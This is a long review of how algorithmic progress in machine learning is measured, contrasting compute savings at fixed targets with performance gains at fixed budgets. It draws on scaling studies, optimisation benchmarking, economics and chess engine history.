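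Two larger studies found bigger savings that grow with compute. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) reports more than 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters, varying both expert size and model size. By its fit, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense Transformer trained with 20 times as much. Extrapolated past 10²⁵ FLOP, far beyond the experiments, the fit gives a saving of more than 40-fold.

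Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They also found that the saving increased with compute, and predicted a more than sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP for a well-chosen design. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute, but the two models' final losses were within about 0.01 nats of each other. It averaged 45.5 on a set of tests, against 44.0 for the dense model. This supports the predicted saving at one scale, but a single pair of models can't show that the saving keeps growing.

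Earlier work had found the opposite. In 2022, Clark and colleagues reported that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models faded as models grew, but they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Tian and colleagues show that at a given budget, a mixture-of-experts model does best with less compute per token and more tokens than a dense model. A fixed dataset therefore leaves it undertrained, increasingly so as models grow, a criticism Krajewski and colleagues also make. This undertraining was enough to make a growing advantage appear to shrink.

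The two newer studies still disagree about the size of the saving. Tian and colleagues attribute the higher estimate partly to training settings that didn't change with the compute budget, and partly to a base design that used a smaller share of its experts for each token. Theory doesn't settle whether the saving must grow with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling formula and leaves the exponents unchanged. Under those conditions, the saving would stay roughly the same at every scale.

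Even if the saving does grow with scale, it grows slowly. An increase from 20-fold to 40-fold between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP is growth of about 15 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. The formula that Tian and colleagues fitted implies roughly 25 percent. By comparison, the Transformer's saving over the LSTM, measured at the Transformer's loss, grows by about 140 percent per tenfold increase.

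Forethought argues that the original study therefore understates how much progress depends on scale. Correcting for this would also change the comparison with dense Transformers, where the measured saving didn't grow. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, the saving over dense Transformers would grow by about 9 to 15 percent a year, still far below the 63 percent measured against LSTMs.

### Data whose advantage shrinks

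Better training data is the main rival explanation for fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test it. They estimate from earlier studies that it reduces the compute needed by up to a factor of three, but consider the figure too uncertain to include in their total.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer data with the gains from newer training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published recipe for training a Transformer and one public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because losses on different texts aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score 12.0-fold compared with the oldest data, and the newest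 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold compared with the oldest recipe.

Together, the newest data and recipe cut the compute needed 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying their separate savings would give 44-fold. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, from 2019, was already a Transformer, so their 3.7-fold saving leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. The two studies are compatible, and both find that changes to the Transformer have saved little compute at small scale.

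Patel and Han warn that the data saving may shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training text carefully. A large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn something useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to train on the same text many times, and the model learns less from each repeat.

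*Filtering* means removing repetitive, badly written or useless pages before training begins. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge web archive, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on each version and on the unfiltered sample. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute and the best with a lot, and a model with a billion parameters trained on it reached the lowest loss. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that longer training would ever make it do better on the unfiltered text than on the four milder filters.

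When two scaling curves cross like this, the better method changes at the crossing by both measures. Below the crossing, filtering has a compute saving above 1 and a positive performance gain. At the crossing, the saving is 1 and the gain is zero, and beyond it filtering is the worse method. Once the unfiltered data gives a lower loss than the filtered text can reach with any amount of compute, the saving from leaving the data unfiltered is undefined.

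A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on text from one standard filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. From this pattern, Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens in the archive without that filter would become the better choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their best estimate for the largest pretraining runs, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They still expect filtering to matter when compute is the constraint.

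The pattern also appears in models that learn to match images with captions. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested such models on budgets that differed by a factor of 20. With the smallest budget, keeping only the best 10 to 20 percent of the data worked best, and keeping 40 percent worked worst. As the budget grew, milder filters overtook the strict ones because the small, high-quality sets became less useful with repetition. A researcher who chose a filter using the small budget would have picked the wrong filter for the large budget.

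## Why compute ratios compare across metrics more easily than score gains

A fivefold compute saving means the same thing in image recognition as in translation, but a gain of 3 percentage points in image accuracy is not comparable to a gain of 3 points in BLEU, a score for translation quality. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted improvements into compute. Researchers who benchmark optimisation algorithms have argued about the choice between the two measures in more detail, partly because their experiments take little enough compute to repeat many times.

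### Fixed targets and fixed budgets

An optimisation algorithm looks for the input that gives a function its lowest or highest value. In *black-box* optimisation, the algorithm can use only the function's values at the points it has tried, so researchers usually measure how much work it does by counting those points. They plot the best value found so far against the count, much as AI researchers plot performance against training compute.

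*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a platform for comparing such algorithms, identifies essentially only two ways to take a measurement from this graph. A *fixed-budget* measurement is the value the algorithm has reached after a given number of evaluations, found along a vertical line. A *fixed-target* measurement is the number of evaluations the algorithm needed to reach a given value, found along a horizontal line, and the paper calls this number the runtime. The performance gain compares two methods at a fixed budget, and the compute saving compares them at a fixed target.

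Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets because they want a measure on a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero, so that "twice as much" makes sense. Length is on a ratio scale, but Celsius temperature has a conventional zero, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Runtime is also on a ratio scale, so an algorithm that needs 1,000 evaluations is seven times faster than one that needs 7,000. At a fixed budget, one algorithm might reach a value half as large as another's, but that ratio has no general meaning, because nobody knows in advance how much harder the smaller value is to reach. In the 2022 journal version, *Anytime Performance Assessment in Blackbox Optimization Benchmarking*, they argue that no performance measure other than runtime has a "generic, meaningful, and quantitative interpretation".

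Halving a language model's reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute on the Chinchilla curve, about 1,700 times on the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small Transformers, and about 31,000 times on their curve for LSTMs. "Half the reducible loss" is therefore a less clear statement than "half the compute", even though reducible loss has a natural zero.

### Relabelling the score

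A compute saving also stays the same when researchers report the same results in different units. They can report a model's test result as its accuracy, its error rate, or its *log-odds*, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. All three contain the same information and rank models in the same order.

Let g be any function that always rises when the score rises, and suppose a researcher replaces every score P with g(P). The compute saving survives the change for the following reasons:

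1. A method reaches the target level T with compute C if its score at C is at least T.
2. Because g always rises, a score is at least T exactly when the relabelled score is at least g(T).
3. The least compute that reaches g(T) on the new scale is therefore the least compute that reached T on the old one. This is true of both methods.
4. The saving is the ratio of those two amounts of compute, so it doesn't change.

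When a function g rescales the score, the performance gain becomes g(new score) minus g(old score), which generally differs from the original gain. The argument also applies to error rates, with the direction reversed because lower is better.

In an invented example, two models each use 10²² FLOP. The old model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and the new one answers 90 percent. The old method would need 10²³ FLOP to reach 90 percent.

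| Unit of the score | Old model | New model | Performance gain | New score ÷ old score | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 1.13 | 10× |
| Error rate | 20% | 10% | 10-point drop | 0.50 | 10× |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 1.58 | 10× |

One analyst could truthfully report that the new model scores 13 percent higher, and another that it makes half as many errors. Changing the scale can even change which of two improvements is larger. A rise in accuracy from 50 to 62 percent is larger than the one in the table when measured in points (12 against 10), but smaller in log-odds (0.49 against 0.81).

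AlgoPerf, the contest for training algorithms, depends on this property. The version in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) has nine tasks, including recognising speech, translating text and predicting the properties of molecules. The organisers use a different metric for most kinds of task but score every entry by the time it takes to reach each task's target. If they scored gains instead, they would have to decide how many BLEU points count as much as one point of word error rate. The language-modelling target is a *perplexity* of about 22.3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the target is equivalent to a loss of about 3.10 nats, and an entry would take the same time to reach it in either unit.

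Relabelling the scores leaves the compute ratio unchanged only if it doesn't change the method. Hansen and colleagues limit their version of the claim to algorithms that use only the order of the values they find. Language-model training uses the size of the loss to decide how far to adjust the model. Reporting perplexity instead of loss therefore doesn't change the model, but training it to minimise perplexity would produce a different model and a different scaling curve.

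The argument also doesn't extend to scores that combine several tests. Suppose model A gets 60 percent on one test and 80 percent on another, and model B gets 40 and 98. Model A has the higher average accuracy, 70 against 69. Averaging the log-odds instead puts model B ahead, 1.74 against 0.90. Two indices built from the same tests can therefore rank models differently, and the compute savings measured on them may also differ.

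### The case for fixed budgets

In their survey *Benchmarking in Optimization*, Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) accept that "ten times faster" is easier to grasp than "0.2% better". But they point out that a fixed-budget result is always defined, because every real computation has a limited budget. With a fixed target, some runs never reach it, and the researcher has to decide how to count them.

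The survey describes two common conventions for counting failed runs. The expected running time divides the evaluations used in all runs by the number of successful runs. The penalised average runtime counts each failed run as a multiple of the evaluation limit, usually two or ten times, and averages over all runs. Suppose an algorithm with a limit of 100 evaluations succeeds in six of ten runs, using 50 evaluations each time. Its expected running time is 117 evaluations, while its penalised average is 110 with a penalty factor of two and 430 with a factor of ten. A ratio between two algorithms would depend on the convention and penalty factor chosen.

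Hansen and colleagues reply that a fixed-budget value can exist and still be uninformative. If the budget is generous, two algorithms may both solve the problem before using it up, and the measurement won't show how much faster one was. Tests of AI models have the same problem near their maximum scores, where tiny gains can also correspond to huge compute savings. When a run misses a fixed target, the researcher at least learns that reaching the target takes longer than the run lasted.

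Researchers who use a fixed target also have to choose one. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (2024) proposes a method based on the whole curve, partly to avoid setting targets for each function in advance. Hansen and colleagues reduce the dependence on any one target by using many, each typically about 1.6 times stricter than the last, and can then show how runtimes vary across them. Studies of AI progress often use only one or two targets. Hernandez and Brown, for instance, used the scores of AlexNet and ResNet-50.

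One reason for the difference is how much compute the measurements take. A single run of an optimisation algorithm can supply the runtime for every target it passes, but only if the algorithm would have behaved the same way with a different total budget. *Z2-8177 — Interim report*, a project summary in the Slovenian research database COBISS, describes this limitation for algorithms whose behaviour depends on their budget. Language model developers also choose a model's size and learning rate schedule to suit the compute they intend to use, so each point on a scaling curve needs its own training run.

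Setting a sensible target can take a fixed-budget experiment. AlgoPerf's founding paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), describes one. For each task, the organisers ran four popular training algorithms 200 times each for a set budget, with different settings each time. They then reran the best combination 20 times and used the median result as the target. Hansen and colleagues have a similar option for expensive problems. The researcher picks several budgets and uses the values that a reference algorithm reaches at about those budgets as the targets. A reasonable budget is easier to recognise than a reasonable function value, but the targets then depend on the reference algorithm.

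Many users also start with a budget. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) describes them as asking "what performance can I expect?" from a set amount of time, and adds that programs for tuning algorithms also test candidates within a fixed time. According to *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (2018), Jansen and Zarges introduced fixed-budget analysis because people mostly use search algorithms to find a reasonably good solution, not the best one.

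The same paper compares a new algorithm with a classic one on the toy problem of turning every bit in a string into a 1. At a fixed budget, the new algorithm ends up about 13 percent closer to the solution. The classic algorithm flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change if it helps, so the number of wrong bits shrinks by roughly the same proportion at every step. It therefore needs about 0.14 extra steps per bit to get 13 percent closer, whatever the budget. For a string of 1,000 bits, this is 140 steps, which adds 14 percent to a budget of 1,000 steps but only 2 percent to a budget of 7,000, about what the classic algorithm needs to finish. The difference matters to someone who stops early but barely changes the time to reach a perfect solution.

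The choice of target can even change which algorithm is better. *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020) cites proofs that artificial immune systems, a family of search algorithms modelled on the body's defences, beat evolutionary algorithms at fairly small budgets. But they typically take longer to find the best solution. The curves cross, as they do for data filters that help small models and hurt large ones, so a comparison at one target would miss the reversal.

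Some researchers report both measurements. Doerr, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *IOHprofiler*, a tool for analysing such experiments, treat them as answers to complementary questions. According to the 2020 survey, both views are justified and the choice depends on the application. That seems a better guide for AI than the claim that only runtime has a meaning.

### Equal savings and unequal improvements

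A compute saving has no score units, but its size depends on how much extra compute helps on the chosen test. Suppose a new method adds five points on each of two tests. On the first, each tenfold increase in compute adds five points, so matching the method's gain takes ten times the compute. On the second, a tenfold increase adds only one point, so matching the same gain takes five tenfold increases, or 100,000 times the compute. A reader who sees only the two ratios might think the method was a far greater advance on the second test.

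Equal compute ratios can also come with different benefits. A method that cuts the compute required on both tests tenfold improves the first score by five points and the second by one. If a point matters equally on both tests, the benefit is five times as large on the first.

Davidson and colleagues converted score gains on different tests into equivalent increases in training compute. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, a program that lets a language model explore several courses of action scored 39 points higher than an earlier program. GPT-4 had scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same test, with an estimated ten times the training compute. Assuming the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 39 points are worth 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. On a mathematics test, a new way of training a model to check solutions added 8 points. Increasing compute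 200 times had added 20 points on that test, so the gain was worth about 8 times the compute. If compute had raised HotpotQA scores as slowly as it raised mathematics scores, the 39 points would have been worth about 31,000 times the compute instead of 400.

One technique can produce an even wider range. Google's researchers made Minerva by further training a language model on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text, then had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this was worth about 6 times the compute on a test of school mathematics problems, 12 times on multiple-choice science questions, and 1.2 million times on MATH, a set of harder problems. They consider some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that a straight line doesn't describe how the scores rise with compute.

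Training a model with five times the compute also tends to improve it at many tasks at once, while most techniques help with fewer, so a technique worth five times the compute on one test may be worth much less overall. Toolformer's tools were worth at least 20 times the compute on arithmetic tests and at least 7 times on question answering, but almost nothing on translation, even though they included a translation tool.

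The ratio also depends on the size of the run, as the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM showed. Even a constant ratio can correspond to very different amounts of compute. A tenfold saving cuts 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a 10²⁶ FLOP run but only 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP from a 10¹⁶ FLOP run.

### Input-oriented and output-oriented efficiency

Economists have a similar pair of measures for the efficiency of firms. Ray (2014), in *Data Envelopment Analysis*, an overview of one standard method, explains them with two examples. The manager of a rural clinic wants to immunise as many infants as possible with a fixed number of doctors and supplies. The clinic's *output-oriented* efficiency is the number it immunised divided by the most it could have immunised with those resources. A landscaper has to water a lawn of a given size with as little water as possible. The landscaper's *input-oriented* efficiency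 is the least water that would do the job divided by the water the landscaper used.

Both measures go back to a 1957 paper by the economist M. J. Farrell. According to Førsund's *Economic Perspectives on DEA* (2015), Farrell pointed out that the two are identical under *constant returns to scale*, where multiplying every input by some factor multiplies the output by the same factor.

Output-oriented and input-oriented efficiency differ when returns to scale are not constant. Suppose a firm makes 80 units from 100 units of input, while the best firms make 100 units from the same input. The firm's output-oriented efficiency is 0.8. Under constant returns, the best firms could make 80 units from 80 units of input, so the firm's input-oriented efficiency is also 0.8. But if the best firms' output grows with the square root of their input, they can make 80 units from 64 units of input, and the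 firm's input-oriented efficiency is 0.64.

Conversely, if the two measures agree for every possible firm, returns to scale are constant. Let f(x) be the most anyone can make from input x, and suppose both measures give a firm that uses input x the same efficiency e. The firm makes e × f(x), and the best firms could match it with input e × x, so f(e × x) = e × f(x). Because this holds for every possible firm, cutting the input by any factor cuts the best possible output by the same factor, which is the definition of constant returns.

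Chavas and Cox (1999), in *A Generalized Distance Function and the Analysis of Production Efficiency*, call the disagreement between the measures "rather undesirable" and propose a family of measures that adjust inputs and outputs together. They also show that output measures, like input measures, can be undefined. Ray and Desli measured output at fixed inputs in a study of productivity in industrialised countries, and couldn't report some of their estimates for Ireland because the measure had no finite value.

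Training compute can serve as the input, performance as the output, and the new method as the equivalent of the best firms. In the invented example with parallel curves, the old method scores 50 at 10²² FLOP. The new method scores 55 at the same compute and needs only 10²¹ FLOP to score 50. The old method is 91 percent efficient by score but 10 percent efficient by compute. These figures differ so much because a tenfold increase in compute adds only 5 points.

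The two measures agree if scores are expressed in effective compute, the compute the old method would need to reach each score. The old method's score of 50 then becomes 10²² and the new method's 55 becomes 10²³. Doubling the compute now doubles the score for both methods, so returns are constant, and the old method is 10 percent as efficient as the new one by either measure.

Even so, the agreement lasts only while the saving is the same at every scale. For the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute gives about 24 times the LSTM-equivalent compute, so the saving grows with scale. It was 3,200-fold at the loss the Transformer reaches with 10²² FLOP, but only 340-fold at the loss the LSTM reaches with the same compute.

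## Which measure cross-domain comparisons have used

Since 2020, the main comparisons between fields of machine learning have reported how much less compute, or how much less training experience, newer methods need to reach a given score. Older comparisons, and most of those about chess, estimated how much of the improvement came from better programs and how much from faster computers.

### Software against hardware

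*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collects records for logic solvers, chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation software and machine learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the report, defined algorithmic progress in its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, as "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware". This definition describes performance gained at fixed compute, but only some of the data fit it, because Grace kept the unit each field already used.

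Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year. Each year between 2007 and 2011, solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, took about 19 percent less time on a set of recurring problems. Solvers for mixed-integer programming, which companies use for planning and scheduling, roughly doubled in speed each year. The solver results measure time saved at a fixed target, since the old and new programs have to solve the same problem. The factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used to set a record grew about ten-thousandfold over two decades, so neither the target nor the compute stayed fixed.

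Grace compared the fields by estimating software's contribution relative to hardware's. In many fields, it was 50 to 100 percent as large.

This ratio is the same under either measure, at least when the curves are straight and parallel. Suppose performance rises by k for every e-fold increase in computing power. If hardware becomes H times faster over some period and better programs cut the computation needed by a factor of S, hardware adds k ln H to performance and software adds k ln S. The slope k cancels, so software's contribution relative to hardware's is ln S / ln H. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, a ratio of 50 to 100 percent means that the computation programs need halves every two to four years.

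An analyst who starts from scores still needs the slope, here the Elo points gained per doubling of processor speed, to separate the contributions of hardware and software. For chess, Grace estimated how many points faster hardware was worth and credited the rest to software. Estimates of the slope varied widely. Chess enthusiasts put it at about 60 points. An older estimate of 200 points for a sixfold increase in speed works out to 77 per doubling, while a hardware upgrade on one rating list implied 30 at most. If speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 15 of the 50 points gained each year at the lowest slope and 39 at the highest. Grace attributed about half the gain to hardware and called the estimates very noisy.

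Running two programs on the same hardware avoids having to subtract the hardware's contribution. On equivalent hardware, Rybka 4.1 rated 204 Elo points higher than Rybka 1.1, the best chess engine of 2006. Grace reported this gain in Elo without converting it to compute saved. Assuming 60 points per doubling of compute, the saving is 11-fold, and assuming 30 points, it is about 110-fold.

The time needed to solve SAT problems fell 9 percent a year for those that originally took less than a second and 24 percent a year for those that took more than 100 seconds. A single annual rate for the field therefore depends on which problems the organisers picked.

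Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues describe a later SAT experiment that doesn't require a slope. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran 2019 solvers on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so the newer solvers saved about as much computation as two decades of hardware progress added.

### Chess measured both ways

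In 2022, Tom Adamczewski compared chess engines at a fixed clock speed, which is the fixed-compute approach. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he found that hardware had been about twice as important as software. This result is again a share of progress, and their summary does not include a compute saving.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, an online post, applied both measures to the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The newer version was 379 Elo points stronger on a public rating list that puts engines on equivalent hardware. The older version needed 32 times the compute to match it (uncertainty range 30 to 35). This comparison measures the compute saving directly, and the saving is equivalent to halving the compute needed every 19 months over the eight years.

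The same post shows how inaccurate a converted figure can be. Giving the old engine eight times the compute, roughly the gain in similarly priced computers since 2013, added 189 points, or 63 per doubling. At that rate, a gap of 379 points converts to a 64-fold compute saving, twice the measured saving. The post also reports a gap of 631 points, which would convert to a saving of about 1,000-fold, but it describes that gap as inflated because it comes from testing Stockfish against itself.

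The post divides 189 by each of the two gaps and concludes that compute explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress in Elo. But 379 points is the gap on equal hardware, so the 189 points from faster hardware come on top of it. Hardware's share of the combined total is about a third, half of Adamczewski's two-thirds. Differences in the periods and engines studied may explain some of this discrepancy, but the two studies' results still differ on which factor mattered more in the same game.

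The target matters in chess too. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the researcher finds the least compute the new engine needs to beat it. Christiano's illustrative figure is 1 percent of the old hardware, a 100-fold saving. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the researcher finds how much compute the old engine needs to compete, for which the illustrative figure is 10,000 times the new hardware. The two results would differ if newer engines owe part of their strength to techniques that only help on faster computers.

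*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a much older target, the strength of Garry Kasparov, whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat in 1997. Its author estimates that Stockfish 8 could play at that level on a desktop processor already on sale in 1994, a compute saving of 100 to 1,000 times.

### Compute and samples saved

Hernandez and Brown also applied their ImageNet method to translation and games. For translation, the target was the score of Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, on a standard English-to-French test. Training Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training a Transformer published three years later took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total. Its developers reported that it passed Seq2Seq's score about 20 percent of the way through training. The saving is therefore 4.0 × 10¹⁹ divided by 0.2 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or 61-fold.

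| Older system | Newer system | Task | Compute saving | Time between systems | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | Translation | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT | Transformer | Translation | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | Its retrained version | Dota 2 | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

All four savings are measured at the older system's score, and none needed a slope. But they are much less certain than the ImageNet result. The Go figure combines an estimated 4.4-fold cut in total compute with the point in training at which AlphaZero caught up with the older system. For Dota 2, a team video game, OpenAI trained its system once while repeatedly changing the design, then again from scratch with the final design. Some of the compute in the first run was needed because the game was updated about every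 two weeks during ten months of training. A fivefold saving in two months, compounded over a year, would be about 16,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota 2 results mostly reflect one research group's work over a short time, so their rates shouldn't be grouped with those for vision and translation.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measures progress in samples instead of compute. In reinforcement learning, a *sample* is one step of a system's experience. Samples can be very easy to generate in simulation, but a robot collecting them in the real world is slow and breaks down. Dorner therefore used published learning curves to find how many samples each method needed to reach a set score, and fitted a trend to the best result at each point in time.

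The number of samples needed halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games. For simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the system received exact information about the robot's position and movement, and every 4 to 9 months when it had to learn from images. The full range is 4 to 24 months, although Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cite it as 5 to 18. Dorner considered comparing scores at a fixed number of samples (the "dual approach") but rejected it for the main estimates because a point may be much harder to gain in one game than in another.

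### Savings from fitted formulas

The 2022 vision study and the 2024 language study started from scores and used fitted formulas to convert them. Erdil and Besiroglu collected the published ImageNet accuracy, compute and data of 124 models. Their formula includes an effective compute term:

α₁ + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

The constant α₁ sets the starting level. One year of better methods raises the term by 0.159, and an e-fold increase in compute raises it by 0.154. A year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. This calculation uses the earlier conversion formula, exp(Δb/k), with the year's coefficient as the gain and the compute coefficient as the slope. The resulting halving time is about eight months. The published halving time of 8.95 months is the mean over repeated resamplings of the data, with a 95 percent interval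 from 3.6 to 25.4 months.

This formula estimates the effect of time from models that differ in both score and budget, so it holds neither fixed. The study also selected its models differently from Hernandez and Brown, leaving out re-created versions of old models, which may benefit from newer software, and models from automated design searches. The second rule would exclude EfficientNet, the source of the 44-fold saving on ImageNet.

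Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the same approach on about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their raw evidence was perplexity on collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They estimated how quickly better methods raised effective model size and effective data, dividing the yearly effect of better methods by the effect of more parameters or more data. If the effective model size doubles every T_N months and the effective data every T_D months, effective compute doubles every T_C months, where

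1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The result was 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best-performing formulas gave 7.8 months. The 22,000-fold saving mentioned earlier comes from extrapolating this rate over nine years, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues don't observe even a 10,000-fold saving in their data. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the 22,000-fold saving to scale-dependent methods.

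The 2024 study also made the broadest comparison across fields. One chart shows estimates of how long better methods take to double effective compute in linear programming, SAT solving, chess, machine learning and general computer algorithms, with a line at two years for Moore's law. Typical estimates are one to two years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that language modelling is among the fastest-improving fields, alongside vision and reinforcement learning.

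More recent surveys have kept the unit but mostly stayed within language modelling. Epoch AI's 2026 survey lists every estimate as compute saved, including some that started from benchmark scores. It also cites a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of threefold a year (interval twofold to 40-fold), a threefold yearly figure for post-training from Anthropic, for which the company gave no reasoning, and an estimate that early reasoning models were worth about ten times the compute on mathematics and science tests. Whitfill has argued that the 2024 study's method could overstate the growth rate by up to nine times, because it treats every laboratory's methods as equally good at any given date.

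### The comparisons side by side

The table shows what each study held fixed and how it reached its main result.

| Study | Field | Held fixed | Progress first observed in | Conversion and slope | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Chess | Hardware, by subtraction | Elo | Elo per hardware doubling, used to remove hardware's part | Software about half of progress |
| Grace | SAT solving | Problem to solve | Running time | None | About 19% less time a year |
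| Adamczewski | Chess | Clock speed | Playing strength | None reported | Hardware twice as important as software |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation, Go, Dota 2 | Older system's score | Training compute | None | Compute halves in 25 days to 6 months |
| Dorner | Atari, simulated robots | Chosen score | Samples | None | Samples halve in 4 to 24 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Vision | Neither | Accuracy | Fitted effect of compute | Compute halves in 9 months |
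| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language | Neither | Perplexity | Fitted effects of model size and data | Compute halves in 8.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Language | Varies by estimate | Test or index scores, perplexity | Fitted slopes, or none for score bands | Mostly 3 to 20 times less compute a year |

The machine-learning comparisons since 2020 all report how much of an input was saved, even when the raw evidence was a score. The chess studies instead report shares of progress, which is possible because engines of different ages can play each other on the same computer.

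Converting everything to a halving time makes quite different results look alike. Dorner's halving time for Atari at the baseline DQN score is 11 months, and the figure for vision is 9 months, so a reader could think the two fields are improving at nearly the same pace.

However, the vision figure counts arithmetic operations and the Atari figure counts frames of play, and a method can reduce one by using more of the other. Researchers made Rainbow, a 2017 successor to DQN, more than ten times as sample-efficient at small numbers of frames by training it more often on each frame. Dorner cites a 32-fold increase in compute per sample for one such version. If that version needed a tenth as many samples, it used about three times as much compute overall. The change would count as a large advance in Dorner's table but as a step backwards in a table of training compute.

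The target levels differ as well. The vision figure averages over models of every accuracy, while the Atari figure is for DQN's score alone. Raising the Atari target to the score of C51, a stronger 2017 method, lengthens the halving time from 11 months to 18. Dorner cautions that the C51 estimate is weak, because the record at that level changed only once in three years. In vision, by contrast, measured progress was faster at a higher target.

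Atari also has a direct measurement at a fixed budget, counted in samples rather than compute. With 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, the best median score relative to human players doubled every 23 months. If scores follow a power law in samples with the same exponent for all methods, this rate and the 11-month halving of the samples needed for a fixed score imply that doubling the frames multiplies the score by 2^(11/23), or about 1.4.

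That slope can be checked against a third trend. The largest number of frames used for training doubled about every seven months. At that slope, the best scores with unlimited frames should have doubled about every nine months, but they took twelve. Extra frames may help less at large budgets, or the trend lines may be too uncertain, as Dorner says they are. Either way, converting a performance gain with this slope would not reliably show the samples saved at larger scales.

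The chess and SAT rows also differ from the rest in counting the computation a finished program uses to choose a move or solve a problem, while the vision and language rows count training compute. Hernandez and Brown checked on a small scale whether the two kinds of saving move together in image recognition. The compute needed to classify an image at AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, and at ResNet-50's accuracy it fell 10-fold in three and a half. The halving times were 15 and 13 months, close to the 16 and 17 months for training. These two comparisons don't establish that the savings move together in other fields.

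### Ranking fields by performance gain

None of these studies ranks fields by the performance gained at fixed compute. The closest analysis, which both fitted-formula studies report after their main results, uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In the vision study, Erdil and Besiroglu start from an old model's year, compute and data, change each to the new model's value in turn, and record how much the predicted accuracy rises. They repeat this in every order and average the results. Changing only the year gives a performance gain at fixed compute and data.

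Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the error rate fell by 23.7 percentage points, and Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 65 percent of that, or about 15 points, to better methods. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a later model that used far more compute and data, the error rate fell by 27.6 points, but they attribute only 42 percent of that, or about 11 points, to methods. The later methods account for fewer points partly because the extra compute and data had already removed many of the errors those methods could have prevented. The shares barely change when Erdil and Besiroglu use log-odds instead of accuracy.

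Across all their comparisons, better methods account for 25 to 70 percent of the gain in vision. In the language study, the range is 5 to 40 percent. By this measure, methods have mattered more in vision, but halving times show methods improving as fast in language as in vision, or slightly faster. Rapid growth in compute reduces the share of progress due to methods, even if the methods improve as quickly as before, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that compute for language models grew about a million-fold after 2014.

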